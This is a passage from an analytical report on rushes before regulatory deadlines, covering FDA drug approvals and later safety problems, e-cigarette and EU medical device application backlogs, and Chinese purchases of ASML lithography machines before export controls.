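They then compared the later safety records of drugs approved in those two months with those of drugs approved at other times, and expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another.

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
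|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are so wide that the true effect on withdrawals could range from slight to very large. Discontinued dosage forms are also an indirect measure of safety, since manufacturers often drop dosage forms that sell poorly.

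FDA disputed the results immediately. Its staff could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and deputy director Douglas Throckmorton said FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, FDA's head of drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said in a statement quoted in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

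In July 2008 Carpenter acknowledged mistakes that the FDA had found but said the FDA's own records also contained errors (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The corrections did not change the conclusion. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reported that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline from 1993 to 2005 later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Before the corrections, the figures were 14% and 3%.

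Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, and give an odds ratio of about 3.4. With numbers this small, a few wrong dates could change the result substantially. If correcting the dates moved four of the 13 drugs to the other group, the odds ratio would fall to 1.7.

In the revised data, only 28% of approvals came near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". Part of the gap is probably because the two sides defined the deadline differently. FDA can extend a review by three months when a company submits a major amendment to its application, and it counts a drug approved on the extended date as on time. Carpenter's group counted months from the first submission, so the same drug would appear to have missed its deadline.

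### The 2012 study

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008. The table shows how approval rates changed after the goals took effect. A figure of 2 means that a drug still under review was twice as likely to be approved in that month as a similar drug in the same month of review before the act.

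| Review goal | Two months before the goal month | Goal month | One month after | Two months after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Standard, 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard, 10 months | 0 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

For priority drugs, the "before" and "after" figures are reciprocals of each other, apart from rounding, so each must compare the same month in the two periods. Carpenter and colleagues instead describe these figures as relative to a common baseline.

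The rate rose most in the goal month for all three goals. It rose again three months later, when extended reviews would be due. The study therefore probably counted some drugs that the FDA approved at an extended deadline as if they were not approved near a deadline. If deadlines lower the quality of reviews, this mistake would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the safety of 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, respectively. Drugs approved in those two months also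 had about 70% more safety alerts. The odds ratio for discontinued dosage forms fell to 1.54, too small to distinguish from chance.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. A hurried label could omit a warning that the FDA has to add later, even if the agency was right to approve the drug.

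The evidence about outside advisers is less clear. The FDA consulted them less often about drugs reviewed under the deadlines than about earlier drugs. It also seemed to consult them less often about drugs approved near a deadline than about others from the same years, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The FDA mostly asks advisers about difficult applications, so fewer meetings could mean that officials ran out of time or that the drugs were easier to judge.

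### Later studies of the same question

Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalysed the 2012 data in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported several clear errors and said the study had left out obvious confounding factors (other causes that could produce the same pattern). After they corrected both problems, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant.

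In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs approved before the end of 2009. By July 2016, the FDA had added black-box warnings to 30 of them, and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. Approval near a deadline was not associated with either outcome. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later warning. A study that didn't account for priority status could therefore mistake its effect for that of the deadline, but the 2012 study did account for it.

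Downing and colleagues, a separate team, again found a link. They followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. According to Healio (2017), FDA had approved 23.6% of them near a deadline, and those drugs had 1.9 times as many safety events as the rest (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). The team counted FDA's safety communications as well as warnings and withdrawals, and included biologics (drugs made from living cells), which the 2017 FDA study left out. Either difference could help explain why the results disagree.

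The FDA economists have better access to approval dates, but they work for the agency that conducted the reviews. Carpenter's group was defending its own earlier finding. Downing's estimate is probably the most useful because it comes from outside that dispute and has the narrowest interval. If deadlines do raise the risk of safety problems, a doubling is more believable than the five- or sevenfold increases in the earlier studies, though the FDA results are also consistent with no effect.

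*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 act. This comparison is also sometimes used in FDA's defence, but it is a weak test of the deadline's effect on safety. Even on Carpenter's revised figures, the deadline would raise the overall share of drugs with serious problems only from 5% to about 8%, because most approvals fell outside the last two months. A difference that small is hard to detect when medicine and safety monitoring are also changing.

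### Whether harder cases land at the deadline

Drugs approved just before a deadline could have more problems later because difficult applications take longer to review. The FDA might approve simple applications early and still be working on the difficult ones as the deadline approaches, in which case the problems would be due to the drugs themselves rather than rushed reviews.

The 2008 study offers some evidence against this. According to Harvard Magazine, drugs approved just before the deadline were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind, to have gone to outside advisers or to treat diseases that often put people in hospital. But these are crude measures of difficulty, and reviewers may have had doubts that they miss.

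Drugs approved just before the deadline had worse records than those approved just after it or very early. If harder cases simply took longer to review, drugs approved after the deadline should have the worst records. The pattern therefore favours the deadline explanation, although late approvals are an unusual group because companies have often had to supply more data first.

Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar length of review before 1992. If difficulty alone explained the problems, the two groups should have had similar records, but the deadline drugs again did worse. A weakness of this test is that detection of side effects improved over the period, so later drugs were more likely to receive warnings.

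Downing found that drugs FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, so a fast review is not dangerous in itself, and easy applications probably do get through sooner. But after adjusting for fast reviews, Downing still found more events among drugs approved near a deadline.

The change in the standard goal from 12 months to 10 could provide a better test of whether haste or difficulty causes the safety problems. Approvals moved with the deadline. Relative to the years before the act, the rate in month 10 rose from 0.4 to 7.8, while the rate in month 12 fell from 11.7 to 3.8. If haste is the cause, the safety problems should also have moved to months 9 and 10, but if difficulty is the cause, they should have stayed with drugs that took 11 or 12 months. The published estimates combine the periods before and after the change, and there might be too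 few withdrawals to give a clear answer if the periods were separated.

### Surges in December and at month-ends

Drug regulators also hurry before dates that no law sets. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 US applications approved between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, which is about twice the average for the other eleven months in the United States and about three times the average elsewhere.

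Approvals also rose at the end of each month. US regulators approved 45.5% more drugs after the 20th than in either of the two earlier ten-day periods, and regulators elsewhere approved 50.5% more. The last period is slightly longer in most months, but that explains only a small part of the increase. The FDA, unlike regulators in other countries, approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving. Asian regulators, but not Western ones, approved more before Lunar New Year.

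Cohen and colleagues conclude that this pattern arises because officials like to finish pending work before a break or a new period. Formal review goals would not produce it, because each application's target date depends on when the company submitted it. A yearly quota would not produce it in the United States either, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

FDA replied that the December surge is mostly in the past. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reported its statement that almost 40% of approvals came in December during the 1980s and until 1992, compared with about 12% of new molecular entities now. At 12%, the December excess is about half a month of normal approvals. FDA's 40% probably covers a narrower set of drugs than Cohen and colleagues' data. December's share in their data averages 15% overall, so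 a 40% share before 1992 would leave almost no December approvals afterwards. If the decline is real, the review goals may have reduced the December rush by giving each application its own deadline, while creating a rush before those deadlines.

The table shows how many more adverse events people reported for drugs approved at these times than for other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The percentages follow from Cohen and colleagues' estimates.

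| Time of approval | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| December | +23% | +18% |
| After the 20th of the month | +24% | +8% |
| Week before Thanksgiving | +143% | −27% |

The US results remained after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the number of prescriptions, which matters because drugs that more people take get more reports. They also tested whether regulators leave harder cases until December, and found that drugs approved in December were no more likely to have an unusual chemical structure or a new biological target. Companies did not seem to be timing their applications to get a December decision, and drugs due for a December decision did not have more adverse events. December approvals had more reports in years when a larger share of approvals came in that month, which also fits a rush.

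Other results give reasons for caution. The Thanksgiving figure is implausibly large for a week or so of haste and rests on few drugs. Lunar New Year should serve as a check because the FDA does not hurry before it, so drugs approved that week should look ordinary. Their total adverse events did, but in a further analysis, US drugs approved that week had about two-thirds more reports of deaths and of serious events, and both differences were statistically significant. Haste cannot explain these differences, so chance or an unmeasured difference between drugs can produce results as large as the December ones.

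Cohen and colleagues probably also overstate the precision of their estimates. They counted a drug once for each disease it treats, so 3,312 US applications became more than 9,000 observations, and their margins of error do not fully account for the same drug appearing several times.

For these reasons, Cohen and colleagues' estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year is very uncertain. They used 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union, and about 1,200 adverse event reports for a typical drug. A 20% increase in reports for those drugs gives roughly 18,500 extra reports, of which about 7.6% involve deaths. The calculation assumes that haste caused the whole increase and that the drug caused every reported death. It also omits the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner, which they acknowledge they could not measure.

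They suggest that regulators could either cap approvals in any month at twice the average of the previous eleven months, or review drugs approved in a busy period again before letting them on the market. The cap would do little in the United States, where December's total is usually already less than twice the average.

### Missed dates since the 2025 layoffs

In April 2025 FDA began laying off 3,500 people, while its review deadlines stayed the same. So far, many reviews have run late. RBC Capital Markets estimated that FDA met its deadlines only about 75% of the time in the second half of 2025, according to BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* (2026). FDA told one company, KalVista, that a heavy workload and limited resources had delayed its decision.

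Extensions have also given FDA more time without officially missing a deadline. In 2026 Praxis Precision Medicines sent FDA extra analyses of its epilepsy drug and described them as minor. FDA classed them as a major amendment and moved its decision date from September 27 to December 27. Fierce Biotech's *Praxis faces FDA decision delay as analysts point finger at agency layoffs* (2026) lists several similar cases but notes that nobody knows whether layoffs at FDA caused the later ones.

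FDA has let some review dates pass without setting new ones. In November 2026 it told Savara that it would miss the date for a lung drug whose review it had already extended by three months. BioSpace's *FDA will miss rare decision deadline for Savara candidate after three-month delay* reported that the company's shares fell 18%, although analysts still expected approval. The delay hurt investors more directly than it hurt FDA. In the simple model, K is probably lower now, because one more late decision adds little to an already poor record and FDA can cite its lack of staff.

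FDA staff may have rushed briefly during the layoffs. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, suggested in BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) that staff tried to finish their work in early 2025 while they still could. FDA made 85 decisions in the first half of 2025 and 79 in the first half of 2026. A difference of six is weak evidence of a rush, particularly as approvals of new drugs rose from 19 to 26. FDA has been hiring again but still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026).

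FDA has set much shorter deadlines for a few drugs. Its National Priority Voucher programme, launched in June 2025, aims to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for companies that support government priorities such as lower prices or domestic manufacturing. By January 2026 FDA had pushed back the dates for four of these drugs (BioSpace's *FDA Delays Decision for Lilly’s Obesity Pill Orforglipron, Other Priority Voucher Awardees* (2026)). It delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after finding reports of two seizures, a blood clot and a death. Officials let that date slip when they had doubts about safety, as Woodcock had said they would. The delay can't show whether they noticed every problem in the reviews they finished on time.

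It is too early to judge the safety of drugs approved since the layoffs. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, so many problems with drugs approved in 2025 would not appear until about 2029 or later. The FDA often requires manufacturers to study a drug further after approval, which should reveal some problems sooner, but hundreds of these studies were behind schedule in September 2026 (Hilzenrath 2026, *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*).

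## Applications before e-cigarette and medical device cut-offs

The FDA's tobacco regulators set deadlines for companies as well as for themselves. To stay on the US market without interruption, an e-cigarette had to be on sale by August 8, 2016, and its maker had to apply for permission by September 9, 2020. Medical device makers in the European Union faced a similar sequence of deadlines. In both cases, reviewers received more applications than they could handle in time, so officials extended the deadlines or left them largely unenforced.

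### Products launched before August 2016

A 2009 law gave FDA authority over cigarettes and smokeless tobacco and allowed it to add other tobacco products later. FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products* rule, published on May 10, 2016, added the rest, including e-cigarettes and cigars, from August 8. Any product introduced after February 15, 2007, including nearly every e-cigarette, would then need FDA's permission. Products already on the market on August 8 could stay for up to three years while their makers applied and waited for a decision, but products launched after that date needed permission before they could be sold.

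Companies therefore had 90 days to launch any products they might want to sell over the next three years. *Why E-Cigarette Makers Just Launched a Flood of New Products* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016) describes staff at Mistic working 14-hour days to finish a new device in time. The president of the cigar maker J.C. Newman said the company had tried to do in 90 days what usually took three years.

Many companies met the date with only limited shipments and prototypes, much as shipyards had laid keels for ships they had not yet sold. Some of the new products were old ones with new branding. Reynolds American, which made the best-selling e-cigarette, introduced nothing that summer, probably because, unlike many small firms, it could afford to apply for new products later.

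Nobody seems to have counted the launches, so the size of this rush is unknown. CStore Decisions' *E-Cigs See Market Lift* (2016) reported that unit sales in convenience stores grew 22% in the four weeks to August 7. Even if the deadline caused all of that growth, the excess was only about a fifth of a month's sales. But sales are a poor measure of the rush, because a product only had to be on the market, however well it sold. The head of a trade group said firms that did not plan to comply had dumped their stock. That explanation is puzzling, since those firms could have kept selling existing products for at least two more years.

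### Applications for 6.5 million products

E-cigarette makers initially expected to have to apply by August 2018. In Convenience Store News' *FDA's Deeming Rule Goes Into Effect*, the president of the American Vaping Association predicted that the industry would "shrink to almost nothing" from that month unless the rule changed. FDA granted more time in 2017, but a federal court overturned that decision in 2019, according to a lawsuit by the tobacco company Altria (2026). A judge set a new deadline of May 12, 2020, then moved it to September 9 because of the pandemic (Convenience Store News, *Additional Tobacco Companies File PMTAs for Regulatory Review*).

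Most applicants waited until the last weeks. By July 21, the FDA had received 233 applications of the main kind that fiscal year, according to the University of California, San Francisco (2020). It received 10,184 in August and 4,567 in September, according to *FDA Receives More Than 15,000 PMTAs* in CSP Daily News.

The number of products was far larger than the number of submissions, because one submission can cover many products and FDA counts each version separately. A shop that mixes 100 flavours in five strengths and four bottle sizes has 2,000 products. *FDA's Progress on Tobacco Product Application Review and Related Enforcement* (Zeller, 2021), by the head of FDA's tobacco centre, put the total at more than 6.5 million products.

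One company accounted for about 4.5 million of the products submitted, or roughly 70%. By mid-January 2021 the FDA had processed applications for 4.8 million products from over 230 companies. Simpler procedures for products similar to existing ones drew applications for about 6,800 products from 100 companies and 350 from another 15. So the businesses that hurried to apply numbered in the hundreds.

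GAO's *Tobacco Products*, published in September 2026, gives a much higher count of over 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, compared with just over 1,000 in the previous two years. Zeller reported only about a million more products in the year after the deadline, so either some 17 million arrived in late 2021 or the two counts use different methods. In July 2021, FDA warned a company that had listed more than 15 million products without applying for them. If it applied soon afterwards, its applications alone would explain most of the gap. As with early option vesting, the normal level was too low for either total to be usefully expressed as months of normal applications.

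The table gives Zeller's figures for refusals of the main kind of application by early September 2021. FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* states that such counts are accurate only to within about 10%.

| Stage | What FDA checks | Products refused |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Required forms and contents | More than 200,000 |
| Filing | Enough information for a scientific review | About 4.5 million from one company, plus others |
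| Scientific review | Whether selling the product would protect public health | More than 946,000 |

The company with 4.5 million products had not supplied an adequate environmental assessment. The 946,000 products refused at the last stage were all flavoured e-cigarettes. FDA wanted evidence, such as a randomised trial, that each would help adult smokers enough to outweigh its appeal to young people.

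Before the deadline, FDA noted that companies had listed over 400 million products with it, and it doubted that it could review every application within a year. Judging 6.5 million products individually in that time would have required almost 18,000 decisions a day. FDA still acted on about 93% of the applications, mainly because it could refuse so many at once for missing documents.

### What stayed on sale

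The court had let products with timely applications stay on the market for up to a year. After September 9, 2021, every new product without permission was illegal, including those still under review. But Zeller wrote that FDA could not, in practice, act against all of them. That year it had sent 170 warning letters to firms that had listed more than 17 million products in total and applied for none of them.

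Reviews completed from 2018 to 2025 took an average of 507 days, according to GAO. That average is a poor measure of how long a careful review takes, because one refusal can close millions of applications on the same day. The law gives FDA 180 days to complete a review. Altria alleges in its lawsuit that FDA has never met that limit, and GAO found that the agency does not collect the data needed to check whether its scientific reviews do.

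Almost 132,000 applications were still open at the end of 2025, after an average wait of 1,266 days, according to Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco Applications to End 2025* (2026). Their average filing date was therefore around July 2022, so many of them must have arrived well after the 2020 deadline. Tobacco Reporter's *CTP Director Touts Progress, Future in Statement* (2026) reports FDA's estimate that it cut the backlog by about 70% in 2025.

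In May 2026 FDA announced that it would generally not prioritise action against some unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches. According to National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026), this mainly covers products whose applications arrived on or after November 4, 2021 and passed the first two stages of review. Applications for flavoured e-cigarettes must also include enough data for FDA to judge the products' effect on public health. Having met the 2020 deadline does not seem to be enough for a maker to qualify, and it may have to apply again. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objected in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass* (2026) that big companies could now sell products without a full review. The products remain illegal, but a pending application now gives their makers considerable protection.

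### Europe's medical device certificates

In the European Union, most medical devices that pose more than a low risk need a certificate from a notified body, a private firm that a government has authorised to assess them. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required more clinical evidence and closer monitoring after sale. It was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU delayed it by a year because of the pandemic.

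Manufacturers could keep using certificates issued under the old rules until May 2024 at the latest. After that, even devices that had been in use for decades would need new certificates. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up*, a law firm's commentary, attributes the certification backlog partly to the lack of a permanent exemption for existing devices and partly to a shortage of notified bodies.

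Manufacturers could gain time by renewing an old certificate before the new rules applied in May 2021, and there is indirect evidence that some did. A European Commission survey found 22,793 old certificates still valid in October 2022, of which 17,095 (75%) were due to expire in 2024, according to MedTech Dive. If certificates lasted five years and notified bodies had issued them at a steady rate, about two-thirds would have been due to expire that year. The difference is about 1,900 certificates, or nearly four months' worth at that rate. The true excess could be several times larger, because this method counts some early renewals as part of the normal rate.

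Applications under the new rules came slowly. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's Commission-funded *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. MedTech Dive reported that the pace had not increased, although most old certificates had less than two years left.

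In March 2023 the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage* explains that governments feared patients would lose access to devices that notified bodies could not certify in time. To qualify for the extension, manufacturers had to apply by May 26, 2024, among other conditions. As that date approached, RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported a "last minute" wave of applications in *Notified bodies concerned with dearth of MDR, IVDR*. The Austrian institute's running totals show the wave's size.

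| Two months ending | New applications |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,277 |
| December 2023 | 1,427 |
| February 2024 | 1,336 |
| April 2024 | 2,849 |
| June 2024 | 2,944 |
| August 2024 | 818 |
| October 2024 | 1,197 |

From March to June 2024, manufacturers filed about 3,200 more applications than they would have at the pace of the previous eight months, or about five months' worth. A small part of the increase may have come from the survey's growth from 45 to 50 notified bodies. From December 2024 to October 2025, manufacturers filed only about 400 applications a month, down from almost 650 before the rush. This slump is weak evidence of pull-forward, because the number of old devices was limited and most manufacturers that wanted to keep selling them had presumably already applied.

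### A slower backlog

Notified bodies had refused only 989 of 31,902 applications (about 3%) by February 2026, although incomplete files were common. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies reported that more than half of submissions were complete on arrival. FDA refused incomplete applications in bulk, whereas notified bodies evidently asked for the missing documents, which is more lenient but keeps the files open. Most notified bodies took more than a year to issue a new certificate after signing a contract with the manufacturer.

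The gap between applications and certificates grew from about 6,100 in October 2022 to 18,100 in June 2025, then fell to 14,900 in February 2026. It is only a rough measure of the backlog, because manufacturers withdrew some applications and one application can lead to several certificates.

Certification has not sped up. The running totals in the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, imply that its members issued about 4,800 certificates under the regulation in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025. Even if nobody applied again, closing the gap at the rates in the two surveys would take until some time between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, the same dates as the two extended deadlines. Some of the applications only concern changes to new certificates, so the old devices may be certified sooner, but there is little room for delay.

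Some manufacturers have dropped products instead. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges because the new rules were complex. Extending the deadline gave them more time but did not make certification cheaper.

### Why officials gave way

Simple arithmetic explains much of what happened in both cases. If N applications arrive together and the reviewer completes m a month, the last applicant waits N/m months. Suppose products can stay on sale for T months after applying. Everyone gets a decision in time only if

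N ≤ m × T

If companies submit more applications than officials can review by the deadline, officials must remove unreviewed products from the market, review them hastily, or allow more time. Removing them punishes companies for the regulator's delay, and allowing more time is easiest for officials in the short run.

The type of product affected how officials gave way. European governments changed the law because they could not risk hospitals running out of devices, and one person quoted by RAPS warned that operating rooms might close. FDA had no comparable reason to protect the supply of flavoured e-cigarettes, and a court had already rejected its attempt to grant more time. It kept the deadline but lacked the means to remove all the products that missed it from the market.

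### Preparing for a date that may move

Once officials have extended one deadline, companies have reason to doubt the next. Let q be the chance that officials enforce the date, L what a company would lose if its product had to leave the market, and s what it saves by waiting. Applying in time pays if

q × L > s

If L is €1 million and s is €200,000 (both invented figures), a company should apply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one in five. That chance depends on what other companies do, since officials are less likely to enforce a deadline if doing so would remove thousands of products at once. A company that expects its competitors to wait should therefore wait too. If they all reason this way, the extension they expected becomes very likely, and a company that paid to be ready on time has gained little.

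Device makers may have shown little urgency in October 2022 because they hoped for an extension, which the EU granted five months later. But the cost of new clinical evidence or the difficulty of finding an available notified body could also explain it. The surveys did not cover what manufacturers expected, so the effect of hoping for an extension has not been measured. E-cigarette makers who ignored the original 2018 deadline were right to do so, since the FDA postponed it.

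Doubt about the 2027 truck standard discouraged early buying. When companies must apply to stay on the market, the same kind of doubt can make the final rush larger, because they put off their applications until they are sure the deadline won't be postponed.

A conditional extension reduces the reward for waiting. The EU's 2023 extension helped only manufacturers that applied by May 2024, and many applied in the last three months before that deadline. The extension brought in applications, but they were often incomplete. Under FDA's stricter 2026 enforcement policy, an application must pass two checks before it offers any protection, so submitting a poor one gains nothing.

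Device makers have a new reason to wait. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (December 16, 2025) would replace the five-year limit on certificates with continuing reviews and move some devices into lower risk classes, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) acknowledges that repeated extensions had not solved the underlying problems. The European Parliament's health committee backed the reform on December 3, 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament should vote between December 14 and 17, before negotiations with national governments.

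Meanwhile, manufacturers of higher-risk devices must decide how much to spend on getting certified by December 2027, under rules that may soon be eased. Most have already applied, so any that are waiting for the reform will probably be slow to answer notified bodies' questions rather than hold back applications.

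## Chip stockpiling and model release dates under existing AI rules

AI has been subject to rules for only a few years, and the two main kinds, export controls and laws on developers, have had different effects. Chinese companies bought unusually large quantities of chip-making machines, memory and AI chips before the United States and the Netherlands restricted their sale. AI developers do not seem to have rushed out new models ahead of the laws that now cover them in Europe and California.

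### Lithography machines before the Dutch controls

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes most of them. It cannot sell its most advanced type to China, so Chinese chipmakers rely on the next best, called immersion deep ultraviolet machines. In June 2023 the Dutch government announced that ASML would need a licence to export the better immersion models from September 1. The government kept licensing some shipments until the end of the year, so many buyers in effect had until January 1, 2024 to get their machines delivered. An order alone did not secure a machine.

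By the end of July 2023, China had imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines, more than the $2.36 billion ASML had projected for the whole year (Shen, 2023). Imports were $762.7 million in November, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*, and $1.1 billion in December, according to Air Freight News' *ASML’s China sales surged despite secret Dutch deal with US*. Both monthly figures were about eleven times those of the same months in 2022.

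The size of the excess in those two months depends heavily on what counts as normal.

| Normal month | Imports in a normal month | Excess in November and December 2023 | Months of normal imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of November and December 2022 | about $83 million | $1.7 billion | about 20 |
| ASML's projection for 2023 | $197 million | $1.5 billion | 7.5 |
| Average of January to July 2023 | $369 million | $1.1 billion | 3.1 |

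The first baseline is too low, because ASML could not make enough machines in 2022 to fill its orders. The third may be too high, because some buyers were probably stocking up by early 2023. The second is the most reasonable, but ASML made that projection before it knew how many machines its other customers would decline.

### Backlog or stockpile

China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third, according to TrendForce. ASML said it was catching up on old orders. On an October 2023 call, transcribed in Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), chief executive Peter Wennink said Chinese customers had booked most of that year's shipments in 2022. Over the previous two years, they had received well under half of the machines they ordered. When customers elsewhere postponed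 deliveries in 2023, ASML sent the machines to China instead.

The timing supports Wennink. An analyst quoted by TechNode (2023) pointed out that ASML took about 18 months to fill an order, so customers who received machines in late 2023 must have ordered them around mid-2022, a year before the Dutch announcement. Fear of controls may still have prompted some of those orders, since the United States was already pressing the Netherlands to restrict sales.

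The seller, ASML, also rushed to ship machines before the restrictions began. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Air Freight News, the Dutch and US governments had secretly agreed to give other markets priority for immersion machines until then. But the chip industry was in a slump, and ASML persuaded the Dutch government to license more shipments to China.

ASML's sales to China stayed high in 2024, when they should have slumped if buyers had only been rushing to get the restricted models. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. Applied to the totals in ASML's *Financial performance*, those shares come to about €8.9 billion and €8.1 billion. ASML had projected roughly €2.2 billion for 2023.

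Chinese chipmakers had switched to the NXT:1980i, the best model they could still buy. The Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank that favours a complete ban on immersion machines, estimates that they bought about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. By its count, they have only 28 of the more advanced immersion machines. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the NXT:1980i in September 2024 but kept granting them, so buyers had reason to fear a ban and time to prepare for one.

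The estimate of how much of this was stockpiling depends on how much of Chinese demand ASML was meeting in 2022. China took 26% of ASML's immersion machines that year, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026). At that share, Chinese companies would have bought about 68 of the 260 that ASML sold in 2024 and 2025. They bought 179, and the excess of 111 equals more than three years of purchases at the 2022 share. But if ASML was filling only half of Chinese orders in 2022, normal demand was twice as high, and the excess falls to about eight months of that demand. If it was filling 38%, there was no excess. Wennink's "significantly less than 50%" is compatible with 38%, but it covered all of ASML's machines, and customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

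Demand for all kinds of chip-making equipment was also growing. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* puts Chinese imports of this equipment at $27.4 billion in 2023, up 46%. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that China spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. It also describes a new round of at least $48 billion in Chinese state investment in the industry. Some of that money is a response to export controls, but a factory that starts production with its new machines is not stockpiling them.

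Sales to China eventually fell. China's share of ASML's system sales was 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) reports that the company expected about 20% for the year. The falling share exaggerates the drop in sales, because AI was raising ASML's sales everywhere else. ASML expects total revenue of €44 billion in 2026. If system sales make up three-quarters of that, as they did in 2025, a 20% share would be about €6.6 billion, only 18% less than the year before. This suggests that much of the earlier buying was lasting demand. ASML has underestimated that demand before, when it forecast in July 2025 that China's share for the year would be about 25%.

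Another rush may have begun in 2026, though the evidence is poor. In April, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls within 150 days. Clubic's *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (2026) reports that ASML's sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters. But the second quarter was unusually weak, and buyers had probably ordered many of the machines before April. ASML's finance chief attributed the increase to new Chinese factories, though the company has a motive to play down stockpiling, since talk of it strengthens the case for a ban.

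The MATCH Act would also make stockpiled chipmaking machines less useful. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and the bill aims to stop them. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so grandfathering existing machines but not their servicing would protect their owners for only a limited time.

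### Memory and AI chips

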